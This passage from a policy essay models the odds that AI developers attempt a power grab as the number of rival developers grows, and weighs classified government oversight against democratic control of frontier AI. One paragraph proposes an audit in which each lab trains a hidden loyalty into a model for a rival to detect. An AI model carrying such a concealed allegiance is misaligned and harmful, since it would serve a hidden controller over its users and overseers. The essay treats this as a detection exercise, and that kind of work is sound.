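Having several developers also means that more companies might try to seize power. If each of five developers has a 5% chance of trying, and rivals fail to stop an attempt with probability *s*, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.05*s*)⁵. With a single developer that had the same 5% chance of trying and nobody to stop it, the risk would be 5%.

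| Attempts that rivals fail to stop (*s*) | Risk with five developers | Risk with one unstopped developer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22.6% | 5% |
| 50% | 11.9% | 5% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 5% |

Two developers are safer than one only if *s* is below about 51%. Five are safer than one only if *s* is below about 20%, so rivals would have to stop at least four attempts in five. For ten, *s* would have to be below about 10%. Extra developers help only if they make it sufficiently more likely that someone will stop an attempt.

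The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and that stopping one doesn't affect the chance of stopping another. The first assumption would fail if a president pressed all five companies at once. If there were a 5% chance of that happening, and every company gave in, the risk would be 5% whether there were five developers or one.

A sole licensee might also be more likely to try, since it would expect less resistance. If its chance of trying were 10% instead of 5%, five developers would be safer than one if rivals stopped more than about 58% of attempts. Courts, soldiers and voters could stop some attempts too. If they stopped half of all attempts whether there was one developer or five, the threshold for *s* would stay at about 20%. But they would probably find it harder to stop a company on which the government depended.

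Nobody knows the value of *s*. OpenAI and Anthropic could estimate part of it by repeating their 2025 exchange of safety tests. This time, each company would train a hidden loyalty into one of its models, and the other would try to find it. If they often missed these loyalties, the argument that rivals prevent abuse would be weaker. Even if they usually found them, that wouldn't show that they could stop an executive who had already gained control of an army's AI.

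### Classified oversight and democratic control

Ball worries about what would happen if the government alone could examine frontier models. Richmond reports in *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* that Ball objects that the administration is classifying its testing procedures and moving oversight into the intelligence agencies. He fears "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated," with "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective." He says about 15 people are improvising the policy without much knowledge of AI, though that number is his impression.

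Ball now works on frontier AI policy at OpenAI, which could lose sales if the government restricted access to its models. This gives him a reason to oppose such restrictions, but in March he also joined a court brief supporting Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. His warning also applies to arrangements that already exist. The NSA's director decides which models Trump's June order covers, and the agency reportedly uses Mythos itself. An agency that wanted to keep a powerful hacking tool for itself could exaggerate the danger of letting anyone else have it, and outsiders couldn't check its claims against classified test results.

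Under an exclusive license, outsiders would have no rival American model to compare with the licensee's, so only the licensee and its most powerful customer, the government, would understand the model.

Supporters of the Pentagon reply that an elected government shouldn't need a company's consent to do something lawful. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, Michael says he won't "let any one company dictate a new set of policies" beyond those Congress has passed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses.

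This is a good argument against letting Amodei, or any other executive, decide which wars the country may fight. It is a weaker defense of "all lawful uses", because officials often decide in secret what the law allows. For example, Understanding AI cites a report that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought databases of Americans' phone locations without a warrant. The agency didn't think a Supreme Court ruling on location data from phone companies applied to data it bought. Congress could settle whether AI may analyze such data, so that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has to decide alone.

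The democratic argument also counts against an exclusive license, because if a government's only supplier refuses a request, the government has to persuade it, force it or take it over.

Some oversight has to stay secret, since publishing a test of whether a model can break into military networks could help an attacker. But Congress could give a civilian agency cleared staff and full access to the results, and require officials to announce whenever they restrict a model. It could also let the developer appeal to a judge who can read the classified evidence. A sole licensee might rarely appeal, because the government it challenged could end its license.
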